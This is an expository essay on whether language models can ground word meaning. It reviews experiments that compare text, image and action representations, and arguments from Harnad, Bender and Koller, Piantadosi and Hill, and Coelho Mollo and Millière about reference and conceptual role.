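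Joining a text vector to an image vector leaves the numbers in both unchanged. Suppose that every text vector and every image vector has length 1. The joined vectors then have length √2, and the cosine between two of them is the average of the text cosine and the image cosine. If *banana* and *lemon* have a cosine of 0.6 in the text vectors and 0.8 in the image vectors, the joined cosine is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. A word such as *justice*, which has no useful pictures, has only the text half.

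The 2014 model goes further by compressing the joined vectors, which brings out patterns that the two halves share. Emerson replies that some patterns in the text may have no match in the images, and those stay ungrounded. Emerson prefers models that learn from both sources from the start, since they favour word patterns that fit the images. Silberer and Lapata's results support this preference. But Emerson concedes that even these models can end up with components that produce only words, and that a model that learns sentences by matching them to images can't easily handle sentences that can't be drawn.

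How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A probe for yellow can use the colour information in the image half of the joined vector and ignore the text half, so joining the vectors is enough to improve its score. The objection is more serious for the claim that pictures have given meaning to the vector as a whole.

Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the benefit of pictures to words without pictures. They took existing word vectors and trained a program to predict a photograph's vector from its caption. The program first multiplied every word vector by the same table of numbers, and training adjusted this table but left the original vectors unchanged. The training captions covered about 10,000 words, but the table could convert the vectors of 2 million words. The converted vectors matched human judgements better than the originals did, even for abstract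 words.

The program computes each new vector entirely from the old one, so the new vector for a word such as *justice* can't contain a fact about that word, visual or otherwise, that the old one lacked. The program can only give more weight to the parts of the old vector that are useful for predicting pictures. The improvement therefore suggests that the text vectors already contained relevant information that cosines did not reveal.

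Shahmohammadi and colleagues also found that images improved BERT-type language models only when the training text was modest in size, closer to the amount a person encounters.

### What pictures predict better

Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, repeated the 2015 test of Rubinstein and colleagues separately on text and on images. They used 43 properties from the McRae norms, each listed for at least 25 nouns, and the 400 nouns for which they could find enough photographs. For text they used GloVe vectors. For images they ran up to 500 photographs of each thing through a neural network for recognising objects and averaged the network's internal representations.

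The image vectors were generally better at predicting form, colour and motion, and the text vectors were better at function and encyclopedic facts. Neither did well on touch or sound, though the test included only one property of each. Both kinds of vector predicted categories more easily than most other properties, so the gap that Rubinstein and colleagues found in word vectors also appears in image vectors.

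The exceptions are more informative than the averages. Images did better than text on "lays eggs", though it doesn't describe how an animal looks, and text did better on "has a handle", though people can see handles. Most things that lay eggs look alike, since many are birds. A round door handle looks nothing like the handle of a bag, but people hold both, and writers describe them accordingly. Images likewise did better for birds, and text did better for weapons, which in the norms include things as different in appearance as a rock, a bow and a rifle.

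A property is easy to learn from pictures if the things that have it look alike, and from text if writers say similar things about them. Things of the same colour are much more alike in how they look than in what writers say about them, and pictures supply colour information that word vectors mostly lacked.

### Text and images with better labels

Dan Oneata, Desmond Elliott and Stella Frank repeated the comparison with larger models in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. They first filled in properties that people leave out of feature norms. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 278 properties from the McRae norms was a common trait of each of the 1,854 things in THINGS, a collection of object names and photographs. The number of things listed as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, the number listed as laying eggs from 39 to 83, and the number listed as dangerous from 121 to 299.

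The researchers then trained a linear probe for each property on the representations from each model. The language models received ten sentences containing the thing's name, and the older word-vector models received only the name. The image models, some trained only on images and others on images paired with captions or other text, received photographs. The researchers did not join text vectors to image vectors, so even the models trained on both received only photographs during the test.

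The main score is the probe's F-score minus the F-score it would get by guessing at random, saying "yes" as often as the property occurs. That baseline averaged 11.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the error in predicting the Binder ratings for the 155 words that were also in THINGS.

| | learned from | properties (higher is better) | Binder error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
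| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |

Gemma, a fairly small language model, scored 10.7 points higher than GloVe, an older set of word vectors trained on far less text. SigLIP, the best of the models trained on both images and text, scored only 0.3 points higher than Gemma. On this test, training on images as well as text gave a clear advantage over the old word vectors but almost none over the language model.

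DINOv2 is the safest example of learning from images alone. The paper also describes Swin-V2 as learning only from images, but the version it lists appears to have been trained on photographs labeled with category names. DINOv2 was trained without such labels and still scored higher than GloVe.

Collell and Moens found, as one would expect, that images help with colour and text helps with facts and uses. Images helped with colour here too, but the image models also did about as well as the language models on encyclopedic and functional properties, and better than the word vectors. Photographs do not show that something tastes good, so the image models must have predicted it from something else in the pictures.

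### Recognising food instead of taste

The most likely explanation is the category shortcut, in which a model infers a property from the kind of thing it recognises. The things that taste good are all food, and a model can recognise food in a photograph. Similarly, many motion properties, such as "eats grass", belong only to animals.

To see how much this mattered, Oneata and his co-workers calculated what share of the things with each property belonged to a single broad category, then correlated these shares with each model's scores. The correlations were 0.41 to 0.59 for trained models and 0.34 for the untrained network, so models tended to score higher on properties found mostly within one category. They were similar for text models (0.56 for GloVe and 0.54 for Gemma) and image models (0.55 for DINOv2).

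A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores, so the shortcut leaves most of it unexplained. The shortcut still weakens the claim that pictures teach a model about function, because two models that are equally good at recognising food and animals will get similar scores on every property that follows from being food or an animal. "Is dangerous", which applies to things of many kinds, distinguishes such models better. Gemma scored 51.0 on it, against 44.8 for CLIP's image network and 38.7 for Swin-V2.

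Models can also take shortcuts when they learn from photographs. Swin-V2 and CLIP both predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because tablecloths usually appear on tables.

### A language model as the judge

GPT-4o's answers decided what counted as correct. Oneata's team compared them with properties that people had listed for things, and for ten sample properties GPT-4o confirmed 94 to 100 per cent of the listed cases. This check can't find cases where GPT-4o wrongly adds a property. If it wrongly said yes to 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 things that don't taste good, that would add 75 wrong labels to "tastes good", and the check could still give a perfect result. Some questions also have no clear answer, such as whether a corkscrew is dangerous.

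Such labels could favour text models. If GPT-4o made a mistake because of something that people often write, a text-only model might learn to make the same mistake, and the probe's answer would be marked correct. The Binder ratings, which came from people, provide some evidence against this. If GPT-4o's labels had favoured the text models, those models should have done worse on the human ratings, but they did better, and Gemma and DeBERTa had the lowest errors of all. The Binder test covers fewer things and different attributes, though, so it is an imperfect check on the labels.

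GPT-4o also wrote the ten sentences that Gemma and DeBERTa received for each thing, and a sentence about lemons may well mention that they are sour. To test whether this mattered, the researchers asked for new sentences that avoided the listed properties where possible. In an otherwise identical setup with 50 sentences, Gemma's score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so stating the properties outright contributed little.

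The method of reading a representation out of a language model changed the score by much more than any gap between the trained text and image models. Gemma scored 18.8 when the researchers used only the first layer and gave it the bare word, and 49.8 when they averaged several later layers over ten sentences. The researchers tried a dozen or so such settings on the language models but used the last layer for every image model, so differences of a few points between Gemma and SigLIP or Swin-V2 are weak evidence about the effect of training on text or images.

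### Do text and image models end up alike?

Minyoung Huh and three co-workers argued in 2024 that text and image models are coming to represent the world in the same way, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reason that models trained on different kinds of data are all statistical models of one world, so their representations should converge as they improve. If they are right, a good enough text model would already have learned much of what pictures could teach it.

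Researchers compare how a text model and an image model arrange their vectors, because the 50th number in one model's vector has nothing to do with the 50th number in the other's. One method compares each word's nearest neighbours. If the three nearest neighbours of *banana* are *plantain*, *mango* and *lemon* in a text model, and *plantain*, *lemon* and *pickle* in an image model, the overlap is 2/3. The researchers average this over all the words. For two unrelated models with N words, the average overlap of k neighbours is about k/(N − 1) by chance.

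The other method, Procrustes analysis, rotates one set of vectors until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains. Rotation leaves the distances between words unchanged, so a good fit means that the two arrangements have similar shapes. In 2024 Jiaang Li and colleagues used this method to compare language models with image models and found a better match for larger language models.

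The similarity was also greater for image models trained to name categories than for those trained on images alone. This complicates the argument for convergence, because a model that sorts photographs into *crow*, *parrot* and *kayak* has learned distinctions that people drew in words. Part of the similarity may therefore come from language rather than from the world.

Oneata's group found a different kind of similarity when they correlated the models' scores property by property. Most models had trouble with the same properties, although models of the same type, text or image, resembled each other more than models of different types. The group took this as a sign of convergence, but two quite different models would also agree to some extent if some properties were harder to test, for instance because few things have them or because they don't follow from a category. The same paper cites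 a 2024 study that points the other way, in which people and image models judged similarity along partly overlapping dimensions, but people relied more on meaning and the models more on appearance.

### A model that learned from action

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, extended the comparison to a model that learned words by acting. A simulated agent moves around a small grid containing coloured boxes, keys and balls. It receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue key" and an image of the part of the grid in front of it, and learns by imitating a program that carries out instructions correctly. All the words start with the same vector, so any later differences between their vectors come from what the agent had to do. After training, the agent succeeded about 85 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

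The researchers then compared how this model and various others arrange the 108 possible instructions. Each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in this model overlapped by 0.68 to 0.70 with those in three text-only language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek), against 0.13 for random vectors. The language models overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi concluded that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

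The instructions are so simple that a much cruder similarity might produce these numbers. Each one combines one of six opening phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away", "avoid") with one of six colours and one of three objects, so it shares its opening phrase with 17 others. If two models both grouped the instructions by opening phrase and had nothing else in common, an instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in each model would come from the same 17 instructions. The expected overlap would then be 15/17, or 0.88. The table compares this figure with the measured results.

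| neighbours compared | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random vectors | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| action model and language models | 0.04–0.05 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.68–0.70 |
| grouping by opening phrase only | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The measured overlap is below the figure for simple grouping at every size. The models may have more in common than simple grouping, but these results can be explained without assuming so. The models agreed on an instruction's single nearest neighbour only about one time in twenty.

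The two measures also gave different results for BLIP, a model trained on images and captions. BLIP matched the action model about as well as the language models did on 15 neighbours (0.66), but worse under Procrustes analysis, where 0 is a perfect fit and unrelated vectors score about 1. The language models scored 0.75 to 0.80, and BLIP scored above 0.85. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar arrangements don't show that the models understand the instructions in the same way.

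### From the word "bird" to a picture of one

A stronger test is whether something a model learned only from text works on pictures. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected DINOv2, an image model that had never trained on text, to a small text-only Qwen3 model. They froze both models and trained only a network that converts DINOv2's output into input for Qwen3.

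The training consisted of questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, the researchers removed every question that required recognising a broader category, such as *animal* or *bird*. The system still answered questions about these categories in new photographs well above chance. When the researchers replaced the language model with an untrained copy, the results fell close to chance, so the knowledge that koalas are animals must have come from text.

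The researchers next changed which pictures went with which names. If the language model were applying a rule that every crow is a bird, it should not matter what the pictures labeled *crow* show. When pictures of kayaks had the label *crow* and pictures of hummus had the label *cardinal*, the system did no better than chance on broader categories. When the researchers shuffled names only within a category, so that pictures of penguins had the label *crow*, it did as well as with the correct names. The system could therefore use the language model's information about categories only if the members of a category looked alike. In the original experiment, the system also did better on categories whose members look more alike, but how well the language model had learned a category from text made no detectable difference.

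This is better evidence for the convergence claim than a neighbour count, because it shows that the two arrangements correspond closely enough to be useful. But a further experiment shows that the correspondence can be loose. The researchers swapped whole categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies. The average score on broader categories was 51.5 with the swapped pictures, 57.5 with the correct ones and 34.7 by chance. The difference between swapped and correct pictures was not statistically significant. A system trained this way could pass by answering that a picture of school supplies contains a bird. It needs groups of similar pictures to match groups of related words, but nothing in the language model prevents it from matching the wrong groups.

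What a model learned from text can also override the image. Xu and colleagues cite recent studies in which models that take both images and text sometimes answered without relying on the image. One such mistake is saying that a dog has four legs when the dog in the photograph has three.

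## Can any amount of text connect words to the things they stand for?

When researchers connected a text-only language model to an image model, labelled photographs linked some words to things, and what the language model had learned from text extended those links to broader categories. Whether text alone could link words to things is as much a philosophical question as an experimental one, and researchers are split on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the participating language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

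### A dictionary in an unknown language

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to other unknown words, and looking those up leads to more. A person who already spoke another language might manage it, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on what they know of the world. For someone with no first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible. He compares this second learner to a computer program that only manipulates symbols. The symbol grounding problem is how such a program's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on a human reader. His argument runs like this:

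1. A symbol that is connected only to other symbols can get a meaning only from them.
2. If none of those symbols has a meaning yet, they have nothing to pass on.
3. In a program that only manipulates symbols, every symbol is connected only to other symbols.
4. So its symbols have no meanings of their own. They mean something only to the people who read them, like the words in a book.

Most later replies either deny step 2, arguing that a rich enough pattern of relations between symbols already amounts to meaning, or deny step 3, arguing that text has connections to the world that a dictionary lacks.

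Harnad's own proposed solution is for a system first to learn to recognise some kinds of things from sensory input and attach names to them, and then to build other meanings by combining the names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad says that *zebra* inherits its grounding from the other two words. If he is right, only a basic stock of words needs a direct link to the senses.

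Harnad was criticizing the symbolic AI of the time, which followed explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them to connect names to sensory input. A text-only language model is a neural network without that input. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that such a model seems to face the same difficulty, with vectors in place of symbols.

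### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's worry to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, posing as the other.

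Small talk goes well. Then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to, so it sends something that followed similar messages in the past, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has no useful answer.

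Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate. The argument is then:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not form.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Data that contain only form do not carry enough information to learn that relation.
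4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Step 3 is the claim that form doesn't carry meaning. The first two steps do not imply it, because people often use the traces of things they can't observe to learn about those things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Human thought likewise produced the text. Bender and Koller support step 3 with thought experiments, so much of their argument depends on how convincing those are.

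The octopus story predicts that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and that its messages would eventually give it away. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But current models give sensible advice about bears and catapults, so the second prediction has failed for language models, though the first still holds. Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people constantly say new things, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Language models don't need to, because they generalise. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story without the second prediction, and allow that the islander might never notice.

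Two stricter thought experiments isolate that prediction. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model has large collections of English text and photographs, with nothing linking the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair because the training data lack what the tests require, and say that this is their point.

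Java is a poor example of pure form because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that pair inputs with expected outputs to check a program's results. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They think it would then have partial grounding as well as form.

They also discuss translation programs that learn from separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. Researchers have also aligned the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary, by matching how the vectors are arranged in each. This is roughly the task of Harnad's first learner, who already has a language.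 Such matching would connect Chinese words to English ones, but the English words would still need a connection to the world.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. According to one study, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In other studies, toddlers learned the name of an object best when they and an adult were attending to it together. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it does not show what a learner with thousands of times more language could do.

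### What a learner can find out by comparing expressions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the question about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can only check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In a language of sums, for example, it could check whether "2+6" and "8" have the same value and learn that they do. These checks stand in for all the evidence that assertions in code or text might provide, so this learner has better evidence than any real model.

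A learner emulates a language if it can turn every expression into a representation that lets a second program, without making any queries, tell whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. Emulating a language is a weaker goal than knowing what its expressions refer to. Merrill and colleagues say that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the real world, an ungrounded system can't have it.

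Emulation is always possible in a strongly transparent language, one in which each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In the proof, the learner represents "2+6" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. It stops at "8" and stores that string's position in the order. It also stops at "8" for "4+4", but at "9" for "7+2". Two expressions have the same value exactly when their stored positions match. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Transparency is essential because the learner tests each expression only once, on its own, and relies on the result in every context.

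Variables break transparency because they let the same expression have different values. For example, "x + 6" equals 8 after the line "x = 2" but 9 after "x = 3". Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. To emulate the language, the learner must know for every n whether "n < M" has the same value as "True".

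If the learner asks about n = 10, 500 and 9,000 and gets three yeses, those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 9,001, where the answer changes to no at n = 9,001. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M would have given the same answers. The learner would therefore build the same representations for two different languages and be wrong about one of them. In this sense the task is uncomputable, although anyone who knows M can easily run every program.

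This is less damaging to language models than it sounds. The definition of emulation allows no errors over infinitely many contexts. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time, as Merrill and colleagues note in a more general form. The proof also doesn't depend on the learner's lack of senses, because a person who could ask only a limited number of these questions would fail too. Real text can also state that M is infinite, which the learner in the proof can never be told. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

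### An experiment with true and false

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether real models can do what the proof shows is possible. (This is a different team from the one that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on sensory ratings.) They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). They trained two small models from scratch on about 819 million equations that paired formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). T and F never stood alone on either side, so no equation gave a formula's value directly. One model predicted text from left to right, like GPT-2, and the other filled in gaps, like RoBERTa.

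The researchers then used a probe to predict from the models' representations whether two new formulas were equal, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time with the GPT-2-like model. With the other model it did no better than guessing, although a more flexible probe reached 64 per cent. The researchers also tested the models without a probe, by checking which symbol each model gave a higher probability of filling a gap, where the correct symbol depended on the formula's value. Both models were right at least 95 per cent of the time.

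The GPT-2-like model succeeded only when its training text included equations of the form a = a. Without them, the probe was correct about half the time, and adding the reverse of every equation (b = a for each a = b) did not help by itself. With both additions, the probe was correct 98.8 per cent of the time. Apparently the model first had to learn what the equals sign does.

So a model can learn to evaluate formulas from form alone, which Bender and Koller had doubted. But the equations don't determine what the symbols refer to. If T means false, F means true, ∧ means *or*, and ∨ means *and*, every equation in the training text is still correct. For example, (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F) means false = false on the usual reading and true = true on the swapped one. The model would get the same score either way, and nothing in its training favours one reading.

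Ordinary text contains evidence that would favor one interpretation of its words over another. People mostly assert what they believe, so sentences they think are true appear more often than sentences they think are false. Merrill and colleagues rely on a similar tendency when they compare text to unit tests.

Wu and colleagues next made the language context-dependent, so that a formula such as ¬T also reversed the meaning of T in certain other parts of the same sentence. This made meaning harder to learn but not impossible. The probe's accuracy on the GPT-2-like model fell to about 80 per cent, and the other model did no better than guessing on any test.

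They also tested the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT on a well-known puzzle about belief. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space may want to meet him without wanting to meet the first person in space. By contrast, anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. A probe had to tell these cases apart in sentences that contained both kinds of verb, so that spotting *wants* would not help. It was right 50 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 51 per cent with BERT. Both models are old, though, and current ones can explain the Superman puzzle.

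### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object to the assumption that meaning requires reference. They point out that *justice* and *wit* are meaningful but have no obvious referent, and that *perpetual motion machine* can't have one. People can reason that a king of San Francisco would presumably live in a good neighbourhood, though there isn't one. *The morning star* and *the evening star* refer to the same planet, but people once thought of them as two.

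Their main example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a country could make stamps of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. Some existing stamps are just barcodes. Nobody has considered all the possible referents, so knowing the word can't mean knowing a list of them. People know roughly that a person pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. Conceptual role theory generalises this by holding that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts.

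The case for language models then needs two further premises. The first is that text carries information about these relations, because people draw on their concepts when they write. The second is that training leads a model to organise its internal states in a similar way. Piantadosi and Hill support the second premise with evidence such as the match between models' colour words and human colour space. They conclude that models probably have some, though not necessarily all, of what makes human words meaningful. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others.

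The stamp example shows that people need more than a list of referents, but not that a network of concepts can do without any contact with things. A person can recognise a glass stamp because they already know what paying is and can recognise a letter, just as Harnad's learner must be able to recognise horses and stripes before they can use *zebra*. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world. On these theories, knowing how to use *cat* includes saying "this is a cat" when one is there, and acting accordingly.

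Words can also have similar vectors but different conceptual roles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Word vectors meet this requirement poorly because words like *hot* and *cold* have nearly the same neighbours but support opposite conclusions. Large language models meet it much better because they can follow an argument that depends on the difference between such words.

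Words such as *and* should be the easiest case for this reply, since they refer to nothing and their use follows a few rules. For example, "A and B" implies A, but "A or B" does not. This difference also rules out the swapped reading of the logical formulas. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model which learned those rules from text would probably have the whole meaning of *and*. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that a model's *and* has no meaning even then. Since text plainly contains the rules for *and*, an objection to this case has to rest on something about the word's producer rather than on what the text leaves out.

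### Maps without a north

The psychologist Max Louwerse holds that language already encodes much of the physical world. People tend to mention nearby places together, so a program can estimate the locations of cities from how often their names occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe similar evidence from a 2021 study of several language models by Bastien Liétard and colleagues. The researchers used the models' representations to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. The predictions were better than chance, and larger models gave better ones.

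Suppose that text yielded the exact distances between a hundred cities. The distances would determine the shape of the map but not its position or orientation. If Madrid is pinned to its true place, the map can still rotate around it. If Berlin is pinned too, only the correct map and its mirror image remain possible. A third pin in Cairo, which is not on a line with the other two, fixes the position of every other city. A text may also give Madrid's latitude, but that is another symbol, useful only to someone who can find the equator.

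Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which tested how much a model can learn from a few links between words and the things they stand for. The researchers drew small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of a special character illustrated a word such as *left* or *north*. They showed models the right word for a few positions and asked about the rest. GPT-3, the largest model tested, could name directions that its examples had not covered, and it made sensible mistakes, whereas smaller models failed to generalise. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the worlds, which is the most informative result because a model that had only memorised the usual layout of maps would have failed.

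In a second test, the examples paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. GPT-3 gave good codes for colour names that were not in its examples. This is weaker evidence than the rotated worlds, since GPT-3 may have learned some of the pairs from the many web pages that list colour names beside their codes. The grids and codes in these tests were also text, so the model connected one set of symbols to another, although a screen would turn the codes into actual colours.

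Text can supply much of a map's shape, and a few examples can orient it. The shape alone might sometimes be enough, because some structures are so lopsided that only one orientation fits. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text because the statistics of how words occur together are stable across languages and other kinds of data, such as images.

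The standard objection is that a structure alone is too easy to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace it to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. For any pattern of relations among a hundred words, one can define relations among any hundred objects that reproduce it. A match therefore shows very little unless something else determines which relations count. The swapped logical symbols are a small example. The image experiment, in which matching bird names with pictures of school supplies lowered the score only slightly, suggests that the difficulty can also arise in practice.

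### The right causes and the right history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the objection about structure but think that language models can still refer to things. They distinguish five uses of the word *grounding*, because people who disagree about it are often discussing different relations:

| use | what it connects | example |
|---|---|---|
| referential | a representation and a thing in the world | *dog* and a dog |
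| sensorimotor | a representation and images, sounds or movements in the same mind | *football* and the feel of kicking |
| relational | a word and other words | *bachelor* and *unmarried* |
| communicative | what two speakers mean by a word | checking that both mean the same dog |
| epistemic | a word and a store of facts | a medical term and a database |

Only the first of these connects a representation to the world. The others don't explain how anything in a mind or a database comes to be about something, and the same question arises for sensory images. To show this, the authors imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would link *football* to sights, sounds and movements, but it would have no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has. In both cases,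 people interacted with the world and the model received only the records. The authors argue that if records of sight don't by themselves secure reference, lacking them doesn't rule it out either.

Their positive argument borrows from philosophers who try to explain how brain states can be about things:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about it through a chain of causes, and if learning or selection has given the state the job of carrying that information.
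2. Text carries information about the world, because the people who wrote it had dealings with the world.
3. Training on human ratings rewards a model for true answers, so it gives the model a job that depends on how things are.
4. So some language models have internal states that refer to things, without a camera or a body.

Smoke illustrates the first half of step 1 because it carries information about fire. But smoke can't be wrong about fire, and a representation must be able to be wrong. Having a function makes error possible. For example, cells in the visual system that evolved to detect edges are in error when they fire and there is no edge.

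For step 2, Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of enriched uranium. Most people who talk about it have never been near any, and learned the word from others who may not have been either, but they still refer to uranium. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar 2024 argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They say that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community in which the names have a history, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. Xie and Alanwar recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech but can still use *elm* correctly, because others in the community can tell the two apart.

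Being a link in the chain isn't enough for reference, since a photocopier can copy the word "uranium" without referring to uranium. In Saul Kripke's account of names, which the community argument draws on, a speaker who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Whether a model has intentions is disputed. Piantadosi and Hill say that it does in one sense, because its words arise from internal states with a conceptual role, and that a large model probably also does some planning when it produces a sentence. Bender and Koller would reply that the reader supplies the intention, as the islander did for the octopus.

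Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need to appeal to intentions, because the job in step 3 distinguishes a model from a photocopier. The weak point is that people decide which answers to reward. If most raters share a mistaken belief, training rewards the mistake. One could then say that the model's job is to tell the truth and the training went wrong, or that its job is to please the raters and the training went right. The training history fits both descriptions, but the argument shows that the model's words refer to things only if the first is correct.

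Step 3 also implies that a model may lack reference before this last stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt could give such a model a job that lasts only as long as the conversation, as when Patel and Pavlick asked GPT-3 for the code of a colour. On this account, the same model, with the same knowledge of colours, could refer to colours in one conversation and not in another. People who think of reference as a lasting relation between a word and a thing will find that hard to accept.

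Replies from 2026 dispute whether the case is complete. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relation that matters, but argues that how to secure it for language models remains unsolved. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, ask what evidence such a claim would need. They distinguish whether a mechanism inside a model helps it succeed now, which can be tested by switching the mechanism off, from whether training kept the mechanism because it helped. In a pilot study of existing word vectors, they found evidence that the mechanism they chose helped, but could not establish why training had kept it. Arguments from a model's training history depend on the answer to the second question, which is much harder to get.

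Their framework also limits what the probes in earlier studies can show. A probe for "is yellow" is part of the researchers' measuring equipment, not the model, so its success does not show that the model itself ever treats the vector as being about yellow things.

### Describing, picking out and experiencing

Some psychologists instead attribute the gap to a lack of experience. Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that human concepts are built from perceptual symbols, so that knowing the word *football* involves stored sights, sounds and movements of the game. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), start from what people can do with the words they know, such as describe what is in front of them, say what they want, follow instructions, and change their minds when told something new. On this view, a model that only matches people's judgements of which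 words are similar has a small part of word meaning and lacks its links to perception, goals and beliefs.

Current models do some of the things on that list. They follow instructions and take account of new information in a conversation. They can describe a scene only if they receive it in a form they can process, which for a text-only model means words. As Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a later blog post, developers now more often build language models into systems that use tools, and a text-only model could get measurements from the world that way. A model's ability to write "I want a lemon" is not evidence either way about whether it wants anything.

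Much of the disagreement comes from treating description, recognition and experience as a single ability. For lemons, they come apart like this:

| | describes lemons | picks out a lemon | has seen, touched or tasted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-only language model | yes | only with someone else's sensors | no |
| fruit-sorting machine with a camera | no | yes | no |
| toddler | barely | yes | yes |
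| adult born blind | yes | yes, by touch, smell or taste | everything but the look |

The argument from form is strongest about the second column. Picking things out requires a way to decide whether a word applies to a given object, and a word vector doesn't provide one. Emerson explains that a point in space can't do this, because the point for *cup* doesn't determine how wide a cup can get before it becomes a bowl. A concept that picks things out has to work more like a region with a boundary, or a classifier that takes an object as its input. A language model contains much more than a point for each word, and can generate a detailed description of how cups differ from bowls. But it can't take an object as input until someone connects it to a camera or describes the object in words.

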